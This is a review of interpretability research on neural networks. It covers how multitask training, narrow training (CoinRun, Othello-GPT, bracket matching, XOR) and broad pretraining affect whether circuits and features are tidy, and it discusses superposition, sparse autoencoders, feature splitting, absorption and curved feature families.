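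A network trained on both versions used one ring for both. The versions differed in an earlier stage, when the task input steered the state towards different fixed points. After that, the ring stored the direction of the response, whichever task had produced it. To check that the ring was shared, the researchers changed the task input from one version to the other in 20 small steps, recomputing the fixed points at each step. The ring moved smoothly and stayed intact. When a fixed point jumped or changed its stability during this test, they treated the motifs as distinct, though they note that a different path between the two inputs might have shown a smooth connection.

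They thought sharing might save space, so they also trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the random noise. These networks still shared motifs. Olah's argument about capacity concerns unrelated features that have to fit into the same space. Here the tasks needed the same computation, and the networks reused it even when they had room for two copies. Shared parts alone therefore don't show that a network is short of space.

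#### Clusters and lesions

Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each stage of 15 tasks, and grouped neurons with similar profiles. The groups matched steps shared by several tasks, such as remembering a direction, remembering a category or responding after a delay. A few tasks had a stage unlike any other, and neural activity in some of these stages was also distinct.

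The researchers then switched off one cluster at a time. Removing the cluster for delayed responses damaged only the tasks that included a delayed response. In those tasks, it barely changed the stage in which the network took in the stimulus, but it stopped the ring from rotating when it was time to respond. Removing the cluster for "anti" stimuli had little effect on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern of damage in 2019 in a network trained on 20 related tasks, and the motifs offer an explanation for it.

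These modules correspond to steps rather than whole tasks. Like the shared adder in Llama, they could give each task's circuit low specificity. A researcher who looked for a separate circuit for each task might conclude that the network was tangled, even though it was clearly divided by step.

Sharing also made new tasks easier to learn. The researchers trained networks on two tasks that together contained the "anti" step and the memory step. They froze every existing weight and trained only the input weights for a new task that combined those steps. The networks learned it about as quickly as networks that had already trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned the "anti" step were much slower, and networks with no earlier training also did poorly.

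#### The effect of the activation function

Whether the clusters were visible in individual neurons depended on the activation function, the nonlinear function each neuron applies to its input. Driscoll and colleagues compared 48 combinations of network type and settings, with three networks for each. When a neuron's output couldn't be negative, different steps used largely different neurons. With the tanh function, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, the tasks were related in much the same way, but each motif was spread across many neurons. The clustering method Yang and colleagues used would have missed these modules.

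Their proposed explanation involves the training penalty on neural activity. Steps that could interfere with each other need separate directions in the network's state. If activity is penalized and can't be negative, the easiest way to separate two directions is to give each its own neurons. Neurons whose outputs can be positive or negative allow many other arrangements. The choice of activation function can therefore make the same set of tasks look modular or mixed to someone who examines only neurons.

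More tasks made the networks harder to analyse. While the researchers followed one fixed point in a 15-task network, anywhere from several to hundreds of others belonging to different stages could be moving too. They usually tracked only the point closest to where the network's state ended up. The boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and the researchers merged neighbouring clusters in two of the lesion tests. The tasks were also designed around common steps, so they were unusually well suited to reuse.

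### Faces and objects

A network may separate two skills more when they have less in common. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed separate parts for the two. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* describes a division by depth, in which the early stages do general visual processing and the final stages contain parts dedicated to faces. Shi and colleagues' penalised arithmetic networks had a similar layout.

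The network's design did not favour faces, and Katharina Dobs notes that, for the network, the training was basically one big task. Whether it counts as one task or two therefore depends partly on how it is described, and the variety of the images may matter more than the number of tasks. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, takes the split as evidence that separate systems are the optimal solution. The result shows that training can produce separate systems, but proving them optimal would require ruling out equally good networks that mix the two skills.

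### Neuron groups in pretrained transformers

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, 2023) looked for similar groups in two early language models, T5 and Switch Transformer. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain several blocks of neurons, called experts, and each token passes through only one of them. T5 has no experts, so the researchers sorted its neurons into groups after training, without changing how the model worked.

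They tested how well each neuron's activity predicted the answers to 576 small yes-or-no problems. Most involved telling apart two meanings of a word, 39 involved checking facts, and 8 came from standard language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They then counted the groups that contained more of the best-predicting neurons than chance would explain. In T5, 34% of the groups were specialised in word meanings by this standard, 21% in facts and 12% in language tasks. When the same neurons were grouped at random, the figures were 25%, 6% and 1%. The random figure for word meanings is high because those problems tend to rely on the same neurons, so a group that contains a few of them can easily count as specialised.

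The groups formed early in training. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from scratch and ranked the groups at intervals by how well they predicted each problem. These rankings had largely settled after about 15% of training, while rankings of single neurons took until about 75%. Averaging over many neurons would make any ranking steadier, but rankings of random groups settled more slowly than those of the real groups, so averaging can't account for the whole difference.

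Broad pretraining therefore doesn't prevent specialised groups from forming. The comparison can't show whether it encourages them, because it was with untrained models, not with models trained on a narrow range of text. Some neurons were also among the best predictors for both facts and language tasks, and this overlap was far more common than in an untrained model.

Interventions gave mixed evidence that the models depended on these groups. In Switch Transformer, the researchers restricted the last four layers to certain experts and then fine-tuned the model. Its average score on seven language tasks was 74.5 with only the specialised experts, 72.8 with only the other experts, and 73.2 with no restriction. After fine-tuning, the model therefore performed almost as well without the specialised experts as it did with all of them.

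T5 was more fragile. Zhang and colleagues ranked its groups by their combined usefulness for four language tasks and added noise to the top 10% in the last four layers, about 3% of the model's groups. Average accuracy fell by nearly 30%, to roughly the level of guessing. Disturbing more than 6% of the groups in those layers did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually selected neurons, both on the four tasks used for the ranking and on five others. Some overlap between tasks was likely because the ranking favoured groups that were useful for several of them. But the damage to the other five tasks shows that the groups also mattered for tasks not used in the ranking, so a module in T5, as in the recurrent networks, was not necessarily a separate circuit for one task.

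## Narrowly trained networks that are hard to interpret

Training on a single task doesn't guarantee a tidy network. When Hilton and colleagues tested their diversity hypothesis on the video game CoinRun, they could interpret most of a network's features only if it had trained on thousands of levels. Small networks that play Othello, match brackets or compute one logic gate have also been harder to explain than you would expect from their tasks.

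### CoinRun with few levels and many

In CoinRun, a character jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network takes one frame at a time as input and outputs an action and an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. Hilton and colleagues measured how much each part of a hidden layer raised or lowered that estimate, then reduced these effects to a few features. In a network trained on an unlimited supply of levels, the features matched objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

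To test the buzzsaw feature, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers could no longer use it. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, so the interpretable feature was only part of the mechanism.

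They then varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers separately scored eight features from each network, without seeing how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same objects and had a sensible effect on the estimate. The table shows averages over the two networks and, for the feature scores, over the two researchers as well.

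| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores | Unseen levels completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 4–53% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 6–23% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 10–21% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 24–45% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 54–90% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 75–90% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 70–96% | 99% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so these differences did not show up in training performance. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained before the end of each level, and its features detected irrelevant background objects. The dip after 100 levels comes mostly from a single high score. One researcher judged 52.5% of a 100-level network's features interpretable, while the other judged only 8.75% of them interpretable. Without the higher score, the average for 100 levels would be 9%.

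The scoring had other weaknesses. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels, because the estimate rose more smoothly in networks that had memorised their levels. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the results mainly illustrative and still consider the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The sharper test of Olah's argument against the diversity hypothesis would use a network with ample capacity and few distinct examples. The 100-level networks come close to this, and their features were hard to read, as Hilton and colleagues would predict. This doesn't refute Olah's argument, which is about whether features overlap, because nobody measured overlap in these networks.

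Even with unlimited levels, the readable features were mostly in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues point out that this layer detects objects, and that the placement of objects is what the game randomises. The earlier layers seem to have memorised the colour patterns that identify the game's few pictures of objects. The later layers mix combinations of objects in ways the researchers found hard to decipher. Cutting the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five also made the result cleaner, because it concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several.

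### The board inside an Othello network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to continue lists of moves without being given the board or the rules. The version researchers usually study has eight layers and 25 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The move it assigns the highest probability is legal more than 99% of the time.

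To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, researchers use probes, small models trained to predict a property from the network's activations. A linear probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20%, while nonlinear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a complicated form.

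The complication came from labeling discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes linear probes for the current player's discs and the opponent's discs instead. These were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. A disc coded as "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe for black has to combine the code with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. Adding the right vector to the activations also changes a disc's owner in the network's internal board, and the predicted moves change to match. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

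### How the network works out the board

The board representation is clean, but the computation that produces it is much less compact. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues found evidence that the network works out the board with many separate rules, each limited to a few squares. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The same rule doesn't apply elsewhere on the board, so other squares need their own neurons. The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

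Legal moves depend on similar neurons. For 75% of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detected the pattern almost perfectly. No single neuron matters much, since switching one off typically lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5%. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single succinct algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues described arithmetic in broadly trained language models in much the same way, so rules of thumb aren't limited to broad training.

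Singh and colleagues automated the search for these rules. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree of up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the network's predictions largely intact, while removing the neurons made the predictions much worse.

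The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to one particular pattern and looked at the 48 squares outside the central sixteen. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but in most positions the network could still predict the move without them. Some of the remaining mechanism may not consist of local rules. Singh and colleagues cite *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* for circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Their decision trees don't cover these circuits.

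A collection of local rules may have gaps, and the network does get less reliable as a game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. They didn't test whether missing rules cause this.

Part of the untidiness may come from the architecture. A person follows a game by updating the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer can't make 59 updates in sequence. By the time it has worked out the board for one move, few layers are left to use the result for later moves. It needs a more parallel method, and it isn't clear that a compact one exists. Lin and colleagues also suspected that the network is much too large for Othello and so has room for thousands of rules. If they are right, spare capacity can make a network less compact, even if it also reduces overlap between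 features.

### Random games and expert games

Networks trained on the same task can also learn very different things from different examples. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared an Othello network trained on random legal games with one trained on championship games. Both almost always predicted legal moves in ordinary play, and they performed similarly on probes.

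To look for deeper differences, Vafa and colleagues took pairs of openings that reach the same board by different moves. A network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. They also took pairs that reach different boards, where some continuations are legal on only one of the two, and measured how many of those continuations the network could tell apart. They then replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether it could still finish the game legally. They ran the same tests on networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan.

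| Training data | Same position, same continuations | Different positions told apart | Valid to the end with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship Othello games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random Othello games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Shortest taxi routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks through the streets | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

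These networks were trained on only a small part of what the rules allow, because championship players avoid most legal moves and shortest routes avoid most turns. They could therefore predict typical sequences well without learning the structure behind them. A probe could still read the current intersection from the network trained on shortest routes 91% of the time, so finding a readable map or board inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it consistently.

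The amount of data may explain some of the difference. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 91 million routes, while the shortest-route network had 89 million parameters and was trained on 2.9 million. But the network trained on routes with simulated traffic also had 1.5 billion parameters, and it did no better than the shortest-route network despite training on 31 million routes. Because these tests measure behaviour, not the tidiness of circuits, they support the part of the diversity hypothesis that links varied examples to general features, but don't directly support the part about whether people can read those features.

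Adding a second game, a different kind of variety, had less effect. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks with the Othello-GPT design on one version of the game or on two mixed together. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear and a move only has to touch one of the player's own discs. Linear probes could still read the board in the mixed networks, though somewhat less accurately than in networks trained on one game. The mixed networks largely used the same representation of the board for both games. Directions found for one game could edit the board in the other almost as effectively as the second game's own directions. Where the rules conflicted, a mechanism in the middle layers tracked which game the moves came from.

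### Many attention patterns for matching brackets

Matching brackets has a compact rule. Each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. A program can apply this rule with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when the program reaches its matching closing bracket. A transformer could do something similar by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had reported attention heads that do this.

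In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time, but most didn't show the expected attention pattern. On one test string, they compared the attention patterns of 40 networks with different random starts by adding up the squared differences between each pair. The average was 2.20 for networks given position information and 2.27 for those without it, not far below the 2.85 for randomly generated patterns.

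The network can succeed without a stack-like pattern because matched brackets can cancel out. If the first layer labels every bracket with its type and depth, the second layer can give an opening bracket and its partner opposite contributions. Only the unmatched opening brackets are then left in the sum, and the MLP can identify the deepest one. Wen and colleagues proved that this works even if the network attends equally to every bracket, in which case its attention contains no information about the brackets. Networks restricted to equal attention were more than 99% accurate in practice.

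Wen and colleagues proved a similar result for weights. Researchers can prune a sufficiently large random transformer in two ways that leave any chosen weight matrix identical but produce networks that compute different functions. These results apply to methods that examine one part at a time, and the team doesn't rule out that analyzing the whole network would succeed. They also found that how much the networks vary depends on their design. When they fixed the first layer to supply only each bracket's type and depth, the average difference between networks fell from above 2 to 0.24.

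The networks hadn't fully learned the general rule, either. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, their accuracy was far from perfect. Inserting a balanced set of brackets at the start of a string shouldn't affect what comes next, and accuracy improved when the researchers penalized the networks for changing their predictions after such an insertion. The networks had been trained on short strings, where their predictions suffered little if matched brackets didn't cancel exactly.

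### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even when a rule is trivial, more than one explanation of a network can pass the usual tests. Besides finding the 85 perfect circuits in their small XOR network, Méloux and colleagues looked for two specific algorithms in it. XOR can be computed, for example, as "at least one input is on, but not both", or as "one is on without the other". For each algorithm, they searched for neurons that represented its intermediate steps and checked that changing those neurons had the effect expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 ways to locate them in the network. None of the similar networks of various sizes had only one valid interpretation of its circuits.

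XOR has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit a network that computes it. But adding noise to the inputs during training increased the total number of interpretations, although it reduced the number of circuits. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't establish which explanation is right, because one with an extra node may describe a completely different algorithm.

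Researchers have since found the same problem in broadly trained models, so narrow training isn't its cause. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five language models, changing only how common the copied tokens were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and a shared core preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers concluded that the extraction method had picked different subsets of one redundant mechanism.

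*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is less reassuring. It varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, and the resulting circuits weren't interchangeable. Whether competing circuits are versions of one explanation or different explanations may therefore depend on what the researchers varied.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three language models questions that needed two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to his enemy, Scar. In each model, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba in this example. Tests of every subset of the 12 neurons showed that in 17 of those 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the switch. This was true in 13 of the 15 cases where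 the model had been less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident after seeing some of the data, so the link with confidence needs another test.

### What modular addition has that these tasks lack

Modular addition has a general rule that a transformer can carry out in a few steps, and weight decay favours that rule over memorising. The networks that are harder to interpret each lack one of these advantages. CoinRun has general features worth learning, since a network that recognises buzzsaws can handle new levels, but a network trained on 100 levels can do well by memorising them, as the addition network could without weight decay.

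Othello-GPT couldn't succeed by memorising games, because it had to continue ones it had never seen. But it could generalise with local rules, and training put no pressure on it to replace thousands of them with something shorter. How short an algorithm can be also depends on the architecture. A program with a loop can update an Othello board in a few lines, while a transformer with a fixed number of layers has to spread the work over many neurons.

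More varied training data don't make a network easier to interpret if an easy shortcut still works. Hilton and colleagues trained a CoinRun network with randomly generated pictures for the objects, expecting it to need more general visual features. A standard method of visualising features still produced only clouds of colour. They suggest that the network could still rely on small groups of pixels, and that researchers should judge variety by what the task requires.

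This account fits the cases, but researchers haven't tested it by varying the length of the rule and the penalty for shortcuts independently. It also explains only why some mechanisms are easier to describe than others. XOR has one of the shortest rules of any task, yet the networks that learned it could still be explained in many incompatible ways.

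## Superposition and feature splitting

Narrow training can leave a network hard to interpret, but broad training may make interpretation even harder, for a separate reason. Varied text contains an enormous number of features, most of them rare, and a network with too few dimensions to represent each one separately can have rare features share dimensions with little loss in performance.

### Two features in one dimension

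Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this packing in networks that compress a list of numbers and then try to rebuild it. Each number in the list x stands for one feature. It is zero when the feature is absent, and otherwise lies somewhere between 0 and 1. The weights W compress x into a shorter list, h = Wx, and the same weights, transposed, expand it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned constants. Training minimises Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature i.

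In the smallest useful example, two features have to pass through one dimension. The network can store only one of them, with W = [1, 0]. It can also store both, with W = [1, −1], so that they push the stored number in opposite directions. The table shows the results of storing both, with b = 0.

| Input x | Stored number h | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
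| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |

If only one feature is present, the expanded list contains an erroneous negative value for the other, which ReLU sets to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, so the output is wrong.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how often that happens. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. Sharing causes errors only when both are present, and the average loss is p²/3. A network that ignores the second feature can at best always output that feature's average value, which leaves a loss of p/3 − p²/4. When each feature is present 5% of the time, the loss from ignoring one is about 19 times the loss from sharing. When each is present 90% of the time, the loss from sharing is nearly three times the loss from ignoring one. A trained network can also adjust its weights and constants, so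 the exact crossover point will differ, but sharing still works better when features are rare because they are seldom present together.

Larger examples behave similarly. A network with two dimensions and five features that were nearly always present stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the five features were equally important and each present 5% of the time, the network stored all of them, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never helps. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

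If the toy model's result carries over, broad pretraining provides ideal conditions for superposition, because a feature for one particular bridge or one kind of programming error is absent from almost every token. Modular addition, by contrast, needs only ten wave directions, and almost every pair of numbers activates all of them. Olah's argument about spare capacity depends on the small number of features such a task needs. The toy model also suggests that a network might keep these features separate even if it were short of capacity, because they would otherwise interfere on almost every input.

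### Sparse autoencoders

To recover features that overlap, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a network's activations. It approximates each activation vector a as a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary:

â = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction for dictionary feature i, with length 1, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. An encoder computes the fᵢ from a, using a layer of weights followed by ReLU, so they can't be negative. Training minimises

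‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation vector has dimensions. The method therefore assumes that each activation combines a few features from a large set.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of varied text. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The dictionaries contained between 512 and 131,072 features, many of them much more specific than that neuron, such as a feature for Arabic script.

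The team had first tried to train language models without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons remained polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a network with one on-off neuron that predicts the next word in four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it fires in two, the network always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings even though no features overlap, so polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to show that a network uses superposition.

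### Following one feature as it splits

The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three features in the middle dictionary, one responded mostly to letters in base64 strings and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. The split between letters and digits also affected the model's predictions. The model reads neighbouring digits as a single token, so a token made of digits is unlikely to be followed by another, and the digit feature gave less support to digits as the next token. At least some of the finer features therefore correspond to distinctions the model makes.

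Features in a small dictionary could both divide and merge to form those in a larger one, so the splits did not form a neat tree. *Towards Monosemanticity* conjectures that an unlimited dictionary would reveal an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise by grouping similar ones.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained much larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also contained features with no counterpart in the smaller ones, including a group about earthquakes. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.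 About 65% of that dictionary's features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

Whether a concept had its own feature depended on how often it appeared in text. The researchers estimate that finding a feature for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues' addition network had ten wave directions and few, if any, rarer features left to find.

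The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Nanda and colleagues chose waves as their units, while the researchers studying Claude took theirs from an autoencoder. An autoencoder might have split the addition network's circles too.

### What the sparsity penalty does

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) argues that larger dictionaries can combine features as well as reveal finer ones. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can give every combination its own feature and activate only "blue square". The penalty on activity favours the second description, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

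The researchers moved features between dictionaries of different sizes to find out what the larger ones add. They used eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Some features from a larger dictionary improved a smaller one's reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller one lacked. One such feature, for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smallest dictionary. Other features made the reconstruction worse because they repeated information the smaller dictionary already had. These were useful only as replacements for existing features.

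They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions themselves. It described 49,152 features in terms of 2,304 more basic ones, using about four for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, fame, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something this breakdown misses.

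Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small models and doesn't rule out such a set. But it does complicate measuring tidiness, because in the same network, a circuit described in dictionary features can have more or fewer parts depending on the dictionary's size.

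#### Absorption

The penalty can also leave gaps in features that seem easy to understand. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responded to most tokens starting with S but not to the token "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction included only a small component of "starts with S", but it compensated by being about five times as active as the main feature would have been. After the researchers removed that component, ablating the "short" feature no longer significantly affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

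In feature absorption, a dictionary activates fewer features by building a general feature into a specific one. Because "short" always starts with S, the feature for "short" can also carry that information, and the general S feature can stay silent on that word. Someone who looked only at where the S feature was active would probably miss such exceptions and think they understood it.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect without any superposition, showing that an autoencoder can learn an untidy dictionary from a perfectly tidy representation. They created four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an autoencoder with four dictionary features. When the original features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one,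 although nothing else had changed.

Absorption depends on the data as well as the method, because it requires features that form a hierarchy. Text contains many such features, such as "poodle" and "dog", since every mention of a poodle is also a mention of a dog. Broad data may therefore make a network look more tangled by giving the autoencoder more hierarchies to absorb. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model dictionary they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers, and changing the dictionary's size or the strength of the penalty didn't eliminate it.

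### Curved families of features

Some features also split because they have a continuous range of values. For example, Llama's representations of the months lie on a circle, and a dictionary of directions can divide a circle into any number of short pieces.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders only on points on a circle. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 features, each feature covered a smaller arc and the total loss kept falling slightly. The data always contained one circle, so the growing number of features reflected only the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder might split the addition network's circles for the same reason.

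Curved features could prevent large dictionaries from finding rare features. A new dictionary feature may reduce the loss more by dividing a common circle more finely, which helps a little but often, than by capturing a rare concept, which helps a lot but seldom. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature covered by n dictionary features is proportional to n^−β, then curved features take up a growing share of the dictionary when β is smaller than α. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary of 100 million features found only 3 million distinct features.

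Nobody knows whether this happens in real dictionaries. When the researchers varied the points' distance from the centre as well as their angle, the loss soon stopped improving and the autoencoders didn't keep dividing the shape. If features in language models vary in the same way, curved families may be harmless.

More recent evidence from a language model suggests that they do cause some splitting. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours form smooth curves or surfaces in Llama-3.1-8B. Moving the activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average changed the model's predictions gradually too, so the model uses these shapes.

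A dictionary could capture such a shape with a few features that together span the space containing it, or with many features that each respond to a small region of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, with redundant features of varying specificity. In artificial data with known shapes, they recovered the shapes by grouping features according to which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other. This approach also found curved families in the language model's dictionary. A long list of apparently separate features may therefore describe a smaller number of orderly objects, in which case the network is tidier than its dictionary.

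Bhalla and colleagues think this could also explain why dictionaries trained on the same activations often differ. There are many equally good ways to divide a curve, and the random initialization may determine which one an autoencoder finds.

### Separating breadth from the method

Feature splitting depends partly on the autoencoder, so comparing feature counts in a narrow network and a broad one doesn't directly measure the effect of breadth. Several experiments help separate the influences by changing one of them.

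One influence is the text used to train the dictionary. In 2025, Charles O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries on a language model's activations for medical text alone. These dictionaries reconstructed the activations better than dictionaries trained on broad text did. The researchers narrowed the analysis without changing the language model. A dictionary devoted to one subject can describe it in more detail, whatever the model's structure. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the influence of the dictionary's training text from that of the model's in Claude, because the two kinds of text were so similar. The link they found between a concept's frequency and its chance of having a feature could come from either.

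Another control uses language models that have not been trained. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that dictionaries for transformers with random weights scored about as well as those for trained transformers on an automated interpretability test. Text has patterns of its own, some of which survive passing through random weights. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that a model learned to compute with them. Changing a feature and watching the model's behaviour is a better test. When Templeton and colleagues set Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest normal activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

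#### Feature counts during grokking

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, held the task fixed and followed the number of features as a network learned it. Their measure gives less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. If pᵢ is feature i's share of all activity in the dictionary, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

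Four equally active features give F = 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must overlap.

The researchers trained a small network on addition modulo 53. The effective number of features fell sharply around the 60th pass through the data, just as the network began to answer unseen sums correctly. They suggest that the network had stored individual answers in many overlapping features, then replaced them with a compact representation of the rule. This matches the removal of memorised answers that Nanda and colleagues observed. The drop also shows that the feature count can change greatly while the breadth of training stays the same. A network that has memorised a narrow task may have more superposition than one that has learned its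 rule.

Bereska and colleagues also tested whether small tasks avoid superposition only because the network has more dimensions than it needs. They forced the activations of transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence into fewer and fewer dimensions. Reversal used about 12 effective features and sorting about 10. With fewer dimensions than that, the networks lost features and then failed, without packing in more features than dimensions. Consistent with the toy model, the researchers suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so overlap would do too much damage. If so, modular addition may be tidy partly because of how often it uses its features, and a single task with many rare features could still lead to superposition.

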